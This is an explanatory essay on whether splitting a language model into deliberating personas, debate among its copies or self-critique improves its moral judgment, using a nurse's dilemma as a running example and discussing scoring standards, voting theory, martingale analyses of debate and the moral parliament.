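# Does splitting one AI model into deliberating personas improve its moral judgment?

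## What the methods are and how a moral judgment can be scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) notes that people increasingly ask chatbots built on such programs everyday moral questions, such as who was in the wrong in a quarrel. By default the model replies in a single voice, but a developer can make it use several by instructing it to write a discussion among a doctor, a lawyer and a chaplain, setting copies of it to argue with one another, or having it criticize its own draft before it answers. A persona is a character, role or point of view that the model takes on in this way. Inner personas are two or more personas produced by one model, either in a single response or by copies that exchange messages.

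To find out whether splitting a model into personas improves its moral judgment, we have to compare its answers with those the same model gives without personas when it does the same amount of work. We also have to define "improve", which is harder because sensible people disagree about the right answer to moral questions.

The idea that a mind is made up of many speakers is older than language models. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence emerges from many simple agents interacting. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) name Minsky as one of the forerunners of their own idea in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. But Minsky's agents are small, separate parts with no intelligence of their own, whereas every inner persona is the whole model speaking in a different manner.

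### How one model produces several voices

A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The code around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If the code always picks the most likely token, the same question gets nearly the same answer each time. Often the code picks at random instead, favoring more likely tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors them. One different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

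Moral verdicts also vary in this way, though less than one might expect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave several models about 2,900 dilemmas three times each, at a fairly low temperature. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%.

Personas work through the same mechanism. Putting "You are a hospital lawyer" before a question makes lawyerly continuations more probable but doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). For anything longer than one response, a developer needs code that assembles the prompts, calls the model repeatedly and passes text from one call to the next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this code the harness. In a debate between copies of a model, the harness pastes one copy's output into another copy's prompt.

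### Five procedures and one dilemma

In a small example, a nurse sees a colleague give a patient the wrong dose of a painkiller. The patient is unharmed, and the colleague, who is already on a warning, asks the nurse to say nothing. The model must choose one of three answers: report the error now, give the colleague until the end of the shift to report it first, or stay silent. The model outputs below are invented to show how the process works.

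Self-consistency is the simplest of the procedures and uses no personas. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for arithmetic and commonsense questions in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 answers to each question independently and took the most common one. If the answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the value a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if aᵢ matches a and 0 otherwise. Nine runs on the nurse's case might give five votes for reporting now, three for giving the colleague a chance and one for silence, so the result would be "report now". The five runs that agree may each give a different reason, such as the patient's right to know or a confusing label on the bottle, but the vote counts only their final answers.

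The vote also needs a fixed set of answers, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the nurse's case comes with three options. Free-form advice has to be sorted into categories first, which is not easy. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 pieces of moral advice into five kinds of verdict, the two people agreed on only 66.1%.

Multi-persona prompting puts the whole discussion into one response. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) named it Solo Performance Prompting in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*. Their prompt, which includes two worked examples, tells the model to list the participants the task calls for and have each contribute what it knows. A leading persona called "AI Assistant" then drafts an answer, collects criticism and revises until every participant is satisfied. For the nurse, the model might write parts for a ward manager, the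 patient's daughter and a union representative. The assistant's draft is "report now". The union representative objects that staff will hide the next error if someone loses a job over this one, and the daughter wants the patient told, whatever happens to the colleague. The assistant settles on giving the colleague until the end of the shift. The model samples all of this in one continuous stretch, so each objection is already in its context when it writes the reply.

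In multi-agent debate, each voice is a separate run of the model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) summarizes the usual protocol, which goes back to Du and colleagues (2023). Each copy answers alone in the first round. In later rounds, each copy reads what all the others wrote in the previous round and keeps or changes its answer. A majority vote after the last round decides the final answer. In the nurse's case, three copies might start with "report now", "report now" and "stay silent". The third then reads two arguments against its position. If it switches, the transcript alone may not show whether it did so because of the content of the arguments or because it was outnumbered.

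Studies differ in what they show each copy. The debate prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) contains the copy's own last response and shortened versions of the others', with an instruction to verify them before answering again. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave each copy its peers' answers, each with a stated confidence from 0 to 100 and a rationale cut to about 140 tokens, which may be too short for a subtle moral argument. The copies can be neutral, or each can receive a persona.

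Self-critique involves only two tasks, writing and judging. Self-Refine, the version that Wang and colleagues compared with Solo Performance Prompting, uses one prompt to get feedback on a draft and another to get a better draft. Suppose the model's draft tells the nurse to stay silent because nobody came to harm. The feedback might point out that the outcome was luck and that the next patient could be frailer. The revised answer then recommends reporting. Some versions assign the judging to a persona, such as a strict examiner, and run it as a separate call that includes the draft but not the reasoning behind it.

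In the last procedure, a reasoning model may produce several voices without being asked to. Reasoning models are language models trained, by rewarding correct answers, to write at length before they reply. This preliminary text is called the reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues found that these traces often read like conversation, with questions and answers, shifts of viewpoint, open conflict and reconciliation. In a sentence-rewriting task, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own suggestion, writing "Wait, that's not a word." In the nurse's case, a trace might read, "She should report it. But the colleague asked in confidence. Wait, she never promised anything." Because no one assigned these voices, an analyst has to infer them from the text. Kim and colleagues used another language model to do this.

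| Procedure | What the voices share | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Weights and question | Random draws |
| Multi-persona prompting | Weights, question and the whole discussion so far | The role that each passage speaks from |
| Debate between copies | Weights, question and, from round two, one another's answers | Random draws, each copy's own earlier answer, and roles if the developer assigns them |
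| Self-critique | Weights, question and draft | The job: writing or judging |
| Dialogue in a reasoning trace | Weights, question and the whole trace so far | Whatever changes of viewpoint a reader can make out |

Every row includes the weights, and therefore everything the model learned or failed to learn in training. If the model never learned how hospitals handle error reports, the ward manager and union representative personas lack that knowledge too.

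### What a gain has to beat

Suppose that the panel of personas gives the nurse better advice than the model's ordinary reply. The panel also wrote more, considered more candidate answers and had a chance to revise, and any of these could account for the difference. Telling them apart takes five conditions, run with the same model on the same questions:

1. One answer.
2. Several independent answers with a vote.
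3. Repeated revision without personas, where the model sees only its own earlier answer and a request to reconsider.
4. Neutral copies in dialogue.
5. Copies with personas in dialogue.

If copies with personas beat neutral copies, the improvement comes from the personas. If neutral copies beat repeated revision, it comes from the exchange of messages. If a method beats one answer but not the vote, the result shows only that several attempts are better than one.

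Bertalanič and Fortuna used a strict version of the revision condition. Their solitary copies received the same revision prompt as the debating ones, including the copy's own previous answer, but without the peers' messages. In a further control, a copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text by itself disturbs an answer. They deliberately left out personas, arguing that when a system with personas does better, it is hard to tell whether the conversation helped or the role prompts simply pushed the model towards answers it would otherwise not have tried. Separating these explanations requires a condition missing from the list, in which personas answer separately and vote without reading one another's answers. Without that condition, a study that finds personas do better than neutral copies cannot show that discussion between the personas was necessary.

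The conditions also have to use nearly the same amount of computation. A comparison has a matched budget when each method may generate the same number of answers. Ferreira and colleagues compared a debate among three copies of a model over three rounds, which produces nine answers, with a vote over nine independent answers. Most of debate's reported advantage on factual questions disappears when budgets are matched this way.

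Methods can be compared at an equal number of answers or an equal number of tokens. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, the two methods wrote almost the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because each copy had to reread what its peers wrote. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matches tokens instead, and adds a comparison with a single answer that has room for longer thinking. The number of answers is a nearly useless measure for multi-persona prompting, because a script with four characters counts as one answer but may be as long as five ordinary ones. The natural control is a single response of equal length in which the model sets out considerations for and against without characters.

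### Scoring a moral answer

Researchers testing moral judgment must choose a standard to score it against, because there is no answer key as there is for factual knowledge, and their choice can decide the result. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reviews 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, 28 tested consistency, and only ten assessed whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept.

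The reference answer is often the majority verdict of human voters. A popular source is the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. These verdicts are easy to collect and, in clear cases, hard to dispute. But a 51 to 49 vote counts the same as a 95 to 5 vote, and the voters may not resemble the people the advice affects.

Snoswell and colleagues object more fundamentally that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, with no reason to prefer one, and that the combined judgment can contradict itself even when each person is consistent. In the nurse's case, suppose we ask three people whether the error could happen again, whether a repeatable error must go on record, and whether the nurse must report. Anna says yes to all three. Ben agrees that the error could happen again but doesn't think repeatable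 errors must go on record, so he says no to reporting. Carla thinks repeatable errors must go on record but believes this one was a fluke, so she also says no. Majorities of two to one then hold that the error could happen again, that repeatable errors must go on record, and that the nurse need not report. A model that scores full marks against these majorities has to contradict itself.

One response is to compare the model with the whole spread of opinion instead of the majority view. If 60% of nurses would report at once and 40% would give the colleague a chance first, a model that chooses "report now" every time matches the majority, but its rate of choosing that answer is 40 percentage points higher than the nurses'. Researchers have begun to measure such gaps. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Russo and colleagues, who found one between human and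 model value profiles.

The spread of people's answers is a better description of what they think, but it is an odd target for advice because the nurse gets only one answer. A model that reproduces the spread will also give people's worst answers as often as people do. The standard also conflicts with several of the procedures above, because any method that ends in a vote removes the spread from its results by design.

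Expert rubrics score a response's reasoning rather than its verdict. The largest set is *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues. They recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion names one thing that a good analysis should contain or avoid and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each rubric. A language model then judges whether a response meets each criterion. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that meets every negative criterion and no positive one scores 0.

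A short rubric for the nurse example might give +3 for recognizing that the error could recur, +2 for considering what the colleague stands to lose, and −3 for suggesting a false entry in the patient's chart. A response that recognizes the risk of recurrence but ignores the colleague earns 3 points, plus 3 more for not suggesting a false entry, for a total of 6 out of 8 points, or a score of 75.

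Scores on the rubrics seem to depend on the quality of the argument and not on which side it takes. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The models avoided harmful recommendations in roughly four out of five cases but met fewer than half of the criteria for logical reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar, who also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, dispute that reading. They had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics by three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human ones, while the same models' open-ended answers scored only 68.2 to 71.9. The models could apparently identify the considerations but did not include them all in one essay. Zhu and Lazar also criticized the wording of the criteria. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion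 should reflect what most good responses would include, but by their count 44% of the criteria broke this rule. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

This result calls for caution because GPT-5.4 chose and rewrote the offending criteria, with another model reviewing the changes, and looser criteria are almost by definition easier to meet. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so a rubric of this kind leaves little room to measure an improvement from personas or anything else. Still, the 18-point change from rewording is a reason to be wary of a five-point gain on any single rubric.

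A second problem with rubrics is that length can raise the score. A longer text has more chances to mention what the graders want, and a panel of four characters produces a long text. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a score corrected for length. With the correction, the largest model led in four of the five model families, up from none without it. A panel that beats a single voice on an uncorrected rubric may therefore have done so only because it wrote more.

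Stability can be scored without a human verdict. If two descriptions of a case have the same moral content, a competent judge should treat them alike. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with posts from the Reddit forum. They also measured how often a model contradicts itself when nothing changes, which was in 8.3% of cases on average. Rewording has to change verdicts more often than that to count as having an effect. The first three rows below cover changes to the story or no change, and the others cover changes to how the researchers asked.

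| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation first, verdict second | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No answer options, free-form advice | 55.0% |

The last figure partly reflects the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into verdicts. The other figures are hard to dismiss, because moving the instructions changed more than a fifth of the verdicts even though their position has no bearing on whether someone behaved badly. Comparing a panel with a single voice also changes the layout of the prompt, and that alone may cause some of the difference in verdicts.

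A model can be perfectly stable and still judge badly, for example by telling every nurse to report everything. A change of verdict isn't always a fault, either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that retelling a story in the third person can subtly alter how intentions come across. The changes were also concentrated in close cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, against 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Some wavering may be appropriate when a case really is balanced.

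Snoswell and colleagues would rather judge models as people judge one another, by whether they are reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, backs them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard is attractive but so far mostly an aspiration. None of the 69 papers examined whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict, which is what one would want to know about a written-out debate. Nearly all of them also used cases that state the morally relevant facts outright, as the nurse's case does. If several personas help by noticing what a single voice would overlook, tests built on such cases will tend to miss that benefit.

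The standards can also disagree about the same change. Suppose the model in its ordinary voice tells the nurse to report now in 90% of runs and to give the colleague a chance in the other 10%. With a panel of personas, the split is 60 to 40, which matches the split among nurses in a survey. The panel agrees with the nurses' majority verdict less often, in 60% of runs instead of 90%, but it closes a 30-point gap with the spread of their opinions. It is also less stable, since the chance that two runs give the same verdict drops from 82% to 52%. Its rubric score probably rises because the union representative brings up what the colleague stands to lose, although a correction for length could cancel that gain. Taking a majority vote over nine panel answers would raise agreement with the nurses' majority verdict to about 73%, but would again open a gap with the spread of their opinions.

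## Theory: when several voices from one source should help

The standard argument for consulting several voices comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. In his theorem, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

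If an odd number of voters n are each independently right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Nine voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, while nine who are each right 40% of the time do so about 27% of the time. Majority voting therefore amplifies the voters' existing tendency to be right or wrong.

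Self-consistency is a vote of this kind, often among more than two answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that for such a vote to favour the right answer, that answer only has to be the most probable one, even if its probability is well below one half. Their guarantee holds once the number of runs, n, exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. Suppose a model advises the nurse to report now in 45% of runs, to give the colleague until the end of the shift in 35%, and to stay silent in 20%. If reporting now is right, Δ is 0.1, and the guarantee needs more than 300 runs. Bounds like this are cautious, and the vote would usually settle sooner, but nine runs are not many for a close case.

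### Voices that share their errors

The theorem depends heavily on the votes being independent. If n votes are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r instead, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes would have the same variance, so that is the effective number of voters. For example, nine voices whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 1.8 independent voters. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective number of voters to bound the error of a vote among copies of a model.

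| Correlation r | Nine voices count as | A hundred voices count as | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Answers from one model correlate across questions: when one run gets a question wrong, the others tend to get it wrong too. This happens because the weights and the prompt fix how probable each answer is, and every run draws from those same probabilities. Two runs on the same question are still independent in the sense that the code draws each answer separately.

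Voting can lower accuracy even when a model's average accuracy is above one half. Suppose a model always answers half of a test's questions correctly and answers each of the others correctly 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 70%, but a majority vote over nine runs lowers that to 63%, because the easy half stays at 100% while the hard half falls from 40% to 27%. Errors across the whole test correlate at 0.43, so the nine runs are equivalent to about two independent ones.

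In practice, a model's answers to the same question vary fairly little. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sampled five answers per question from each of two small models and found an average of 1.45 distinct answers for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that agreement occurs because the answers are correct. The paper also cites earlier findings that the later stages of training, which make a model helpful and polite, reduce the variety of its output.

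Voting affects a moral bias the way it affects the hard half of the test. If training left a model too ready to excuse colleagues, and it told the nurse to stay silent in 80% of runs, a majority vote over nine runs would recommend silence at least 98% of the time, and a larger vote would do so even more often. Voting removes errors that the voices don't share, but most of them share this one. Personas might do better than plain repetition, since each persona prompt changes the probabilities from which the model draws, but the change may not be in the right direction.

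### Why debate may leave expected accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues prove that, in a simple mathematical model of debate, letting the copies read one another's answers does not make each copy more accurate, which would have been a benefit beyond that of pooling. They offer this as an explanation for their finding that voting alone accounts for most of debate's measured gains.

In their model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of all its weights, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to its belief. After each round, the copy reads everyone's answers, its own included, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every copy that gave it. (Statisticians will recognize a Dirichlet distribution that the copy updates by Bayes' rule.)

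The result is that a copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The textbook example is a gambler's money over a series of fair bets, where each bet changes the amount but the average change is zero. The proof takes five steps:

1. Let A be a copy's weight on the right answer and S the sum of its weights, so that its belief is p = A/S.
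2. The copy reads n answers, of which C are right. Its new belief is (A + C)/(S + n).
3. All the copies have the same belief p, so each answer is right with probability p, and C is np on average.
4. The expected new belief is therefore (A + np)/(S + n).
5. Since A = pS, this equals (pS + np)/(S + n), which is p.

In a small example, three copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each one's belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. After one round, each copy's total weight is 8.

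| Correct answers in the round | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The probability-weighted average of the new beliefs is 0.024 + 0.144 + 0.27 + 0.162 = 0.6, the same as the copies' starting belief. Belief in the right answer rises about 65% of the time, but the falls are larger on average than the rises. Counting only how often a round of debate moves the copies in the right direction would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that debate helps.

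The exchange even makes the final vote slightly less accurate. A majority of the three copies is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after it, because all three copies now hold the same shifted belief and are wrong together when it has shifted the wrong way. Liu and colleagues make the same point about longer debates, in which the copies' answers become more correlated as they read more of the same text, so the effective number of voters shrinks.

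The proof works only if each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it reads. This condition holds for identical copies that all read one another. It also holds for a copy that reads only its own previous answers, so in this model revising alone is as neutral as debate. The condition may not hold when copies read only some of the others.

Personas are the exception because they start from different beliefs. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale if all the personas read one another and have the same total weight, meaning they are equally hard to move. If a lawyer persona has a belief of 0.8 in the right answer and a chaplain persona 0.4, their beliefs will tend to converge while the expected average stays at 0.6. If the lawyer is harder to move, with a total weight of 10 against the chaplain's 2, the expected average rises to 0.63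 after one round. With the weights reversed, it falls to 0.57. In this model, then, discussion between personas helps if the ones that are harder to move are right and does harm if they are wrong.

As an empirical check, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five copies over five rounds on seven sets of questions. They call the curves "essentially flat", and most are. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on professional medicine was 80.2% in both the first round and the last. But its accuracy on formal logic fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a neutral process. Llama 3.1 8B gained more than six points in arithmetic between its first and second rounds. One set asked which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or less harmful, which is close to a value judgment. Qwen's copies began at 46.1% on that set and ended at 45.6%, slightly below the 50%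 expected from guessing.

A flat average is also weak evidence for this account of debate, since copies that ignored one another would produce one too. In a second, more direct check, the researchers took the state of a formal logic debate after each of three rounds, ran the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before it. The differences were at most 2.3 percentage points for either model. Each copy in this check read only some of the others, an arrangement the theorem does not cover, so the martingale seems to be a fair approximation somewhat beyond its strict assumptions.

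### What would make debate better than a vote

The model leaves out the reasons that copies give, so a careful argument and a bare assertion each add 1 to an answer's weight. This is a drastic simplification for moral questions, where the hope is that one persona will notice something the others missed and persuade them.

Liu and colleagues add reasons back to the model as "private critique". After reading the others, a copy adds a total weight m to the possible answers, based on its own assessment of what it read. If this critique only reflected the copy's existing belief, mp of the added weight would go to the right answer. The critique's advantage, δ, is the average weight beyond mp that goes to the right answer. With the other assumptions unchanged, the expected belief after a round is p + δ/(S + m + n).

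In the example with three copies, p is 0.6, S is 5 and n is 3. If the critique adds a weight of 2, with an average of 1.6 on the right answer, then δ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and belief rises by 0.4/10, to 0.64. If δ stays the same, the next two rounds add only 0.027 and 0.02, because the same amount of evidence is a smaller share of a growing total. The total gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

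The theorem does not guarantee that δ is positive. If a model judges arguments with the same bias that produced its answer, δ can be zero or negative, and debate then fails to improve the answers or makes them worse. To raise δ, Liu and colleagues trained models on pairs of the models' own conflicting solutions to mathematics problems and rewarded them for reaching the correct answer. Mathematics problems have an answer key. Training for moral critique would need one too, and whoever wrote it would be deciding what counts as better moral judgment.

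Weighting answers by confidence can also break the martingale. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if copies attach a confidence level to their answers, give more weight to confident answers, and are on average more confident when they are right. In the three-copy example, the expected belief after one round is 0.66 instead of 0.6 if right answers count double, and 0.53 if wrong answers do. The direction depends on whether confidence tracks correctness, and the paper cites evidence that language models sound confident even when they are wrong. Its remedy was again training against known answers, with a reward for high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. If a model were highly confident in a moral prejudice, the weighting would shift the debate towards that prejudice.

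The same paper recommends more varied starting answers. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and picked the five that differed most from one another. This raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen, and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Variety makes the discussion more likely to start with a right answer, but it doesn't alter the later rounds, which remain neutral on average.

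However, the proposition behind this assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows, which is most of what one would want it to prove. On a question that the model nearly always gets right, requiring variety introduces mistakes. In ordinary debates without the special selection, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. These correlations are very small, though statistically significant over 26,624 cases.

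In contrast to the martingale result, a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) gives conditions under which debate is right more often than a vote on the opening answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem using an unobserved "concept" behind every response, roughly the right or wrong way to understand the question. Each copy weighs the possible concepts by how well they fit the question and all the responses so far. Debate then does better than the vote if at least one opening response fits the true concept better than any other concept, and some technical conditions hold.

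Responses can now differ in how strongly they favor an option. Suppose that in the nurse's case, two responses each favor "no harm, no report" by odds of 2 to 1, while a third explains how the same labeling mistake could kill the next patient and favors reporting by 9 to 1. Not reporting wins the vote, two responses to one. Multiplying the odds instead gives 9/(2 × 2), or 2.25 to 1 for reporting, a probability of about 69%.

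The same multiplication overstates the evidence when the copies share errors. Hu and colleagues assume that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. If nine copies repeat one weak argument and each counts as 2 to 1 evidence, the combined odds would be 512 to 1, although the copies have supplied little more than one argument. Copies that have read one another's text are particularly likely to repeat the same argument.

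Yoa and colleagues reconcile the two theorems by applying them to different situations. In their account, debate is neutral among symmetric copies but corrects errors when a participant has a strong response. They propose starting a discussion only when the model's token probabilities show that it is unsure of its answer. The theorems are compatible, since they rest on different assumptions. But the proposal would do little about a confident moral bias, because a model that is sure of a bad answer would never start the discussion.

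### Guessing twice

People can improve their estimates by guessing more than once. In an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), participants gave numerical answers to eight general knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, had to make a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger in another group, which made its second guesses three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), a preregistered replication, attributes the larger benefit to greater independence between the guesses.

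Averaging two guesses helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If an event happened in 1800, guesses of 1810 and 1820 average to 1815, which is no better than picking one of them at random. Guesses of 1810 and 1780 average to 1795, which is only five years off. The second guess can be much worse than the first and still help. If the first is ten years too late, the second can be almost thirty years too early and the average will still be closer to the truth than the first.

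Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to produce such useful disagreement. At the University of Basel, 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. The researchers then told 50 of them to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. The other 51 estimated again without these instructions. The researchers also averaged each student's first estimate with that of another student.

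| What the first estimate was averaged with | Gain in accuracy | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated estimate | 0.3 points | 0.12 | 7.9% |
| The same person's estimate after arguing against the first | 4.1 points | 0.53 | 13.6% |
| Another person's estimate | 7.1 points | 0.86 | 17.6% |

Cohen's d expresses an effect in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On these figures, arguing with oneself helps about half as much as asking somebody else. That would be encouraging for inner personas.

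The comparison with simple repetition has not held up well. White and Antonakis reanalyzed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for those who had argued against it. A repeated answer produces a gain of zero, and the original measure was each student's median gain over 40 items. With so many zeros, that median was zero for 29 of the 51 students. White and Antonakis instead compared the median error of the first estimates with the median error of the averages. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, with effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.39.

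So averaging two guesses helped, but the evidence that self-argument helped more depends on the measure used. The original claim may still be partly right, because if we leave out repeated answers, estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth in roughly 14% of cases after self-argument and 10% after simple repetition. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) later defended the effect, but *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024) still describes its measurement and robustness as controversial.

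These results may also fail to carry over to moral verdicts. Dates lie on a scale, so the right answer can fall between two wrong ones, but "report now" and "stay silent" have no average. A compromise, such as giving the colleague until the end of the shift, is not more likely to be right than either option just because it lies between them. The answer to some moral questions is a quantity, such as the size of a fine or each person's share of the blame, and averaging is more plausible there. But it works only if the errors fall on both sides of the right answer. If a model is always too lenient, the average will be too lenient as well.

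Human and artificial second guesses also differ in how much of the first guess is remembered. People seem to gain from a delay, perhaps because they forget their first guess and remember different facts. A fresh run of a model has no access to its earlier answer, so self-consistency already has whatever benefit forgetting can bring. A discussion written in a single response is closer to what the students did when they argued against an estimate that was still in front of them.

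### The moral parliament

A different argument for inner voices comes from philosophy. People often have to act while unsure which moral theory is true. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested handling this uncertainty with an imaginary parliament, which he later called "a kind of metaphor" (Bostrom, 2009). *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) worked out the idea in more detail. Under this approach, each theory receives delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the result is the appropriate thing to do.

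Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliamentary approach with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favors the pie because it is the tastiest. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, which permits only the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts all animals, which permits only the curry. The remaining 20% goes to a ban on pork, which permits the linguine and the curry. Kira would choose the pie if she followed the theory she finds most credible, and the linguine if she chose the option most likely to be permissible, since it has a 50% chance of being so. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it while many strongly object to the pie.

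The voting rule produces this result. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority could then lose, so it has a reason to offer concessions. The delegates don't know that the option with the most votes will actually win, a rule meant to keep an option with hardly any support from winning by chance.

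The parliament is meant to reach a fair compromise given one's uncertainty, which is different from finding the right answer. The nurse's case can show how much these goals differ. Suppose the nurse has 60% credence in a theory based only on outcomes and 40% in a theory of duties to patients. Each theory has its own scale from 0 to 10 for rating the options.

| Option | Outcome theory (60 delegates) | Duty theory (40 delegates) |
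|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | 0 |
| Give the colleague until the end of the shift | 8 | 7 |
| Report now | 3 | 10 |

Without a deal, the lottery would give silence a 60% chance and reporting 40%. The outcome delegates would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, and the duty delegates would expect 0.4 × 10 = 4. Both sides do better by agreeing on the end of the shift, so the parliament recommends that.

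If the dominant outcome theory is wrong and the duty theory is right, the nurse should report now. A test that scores verdicts against that answer would give no credit to either the parliament's compromise or a plain majority vote for silence. On the duty theory's scale, however, the compromise scores 7 and silence scores 0. If the outcome theory is right, the compromise scores two points lower than silence on that theory's scale. The parliament here works like insurance against the dominant theory being wrong, and a test that counts only correct verdicts would miss this main benefit.

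This insurance fails when the nurse is too confident in the wrong theory. Once credence in the outcome theory passes about 71%, its delegates expect more than 8 from the lottery and have no reason to accept this compromise, so silence wins. A true theory in which the nurse has no credence gets no delegates. Bargaining also cannot reveal that the dominant theory is mistaken, because the parliament takes the credences as given. Its 60 outcome delegates all represent a single opinion, so the jury theorem gives no reason to treat their majority as evidence. To become more accurate, the nurse would need an argument that changes the credences.

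Newberry and Ord acknowledge problems even when the aim is compromise. With three equally credible theories, the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it makes decisions one at a time, it can end up with a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series, but making all of life's decisions together is impossible in practice. Real bargaining also invites threats, such as a delegation promising to vote for something terrible unless it gets its way.

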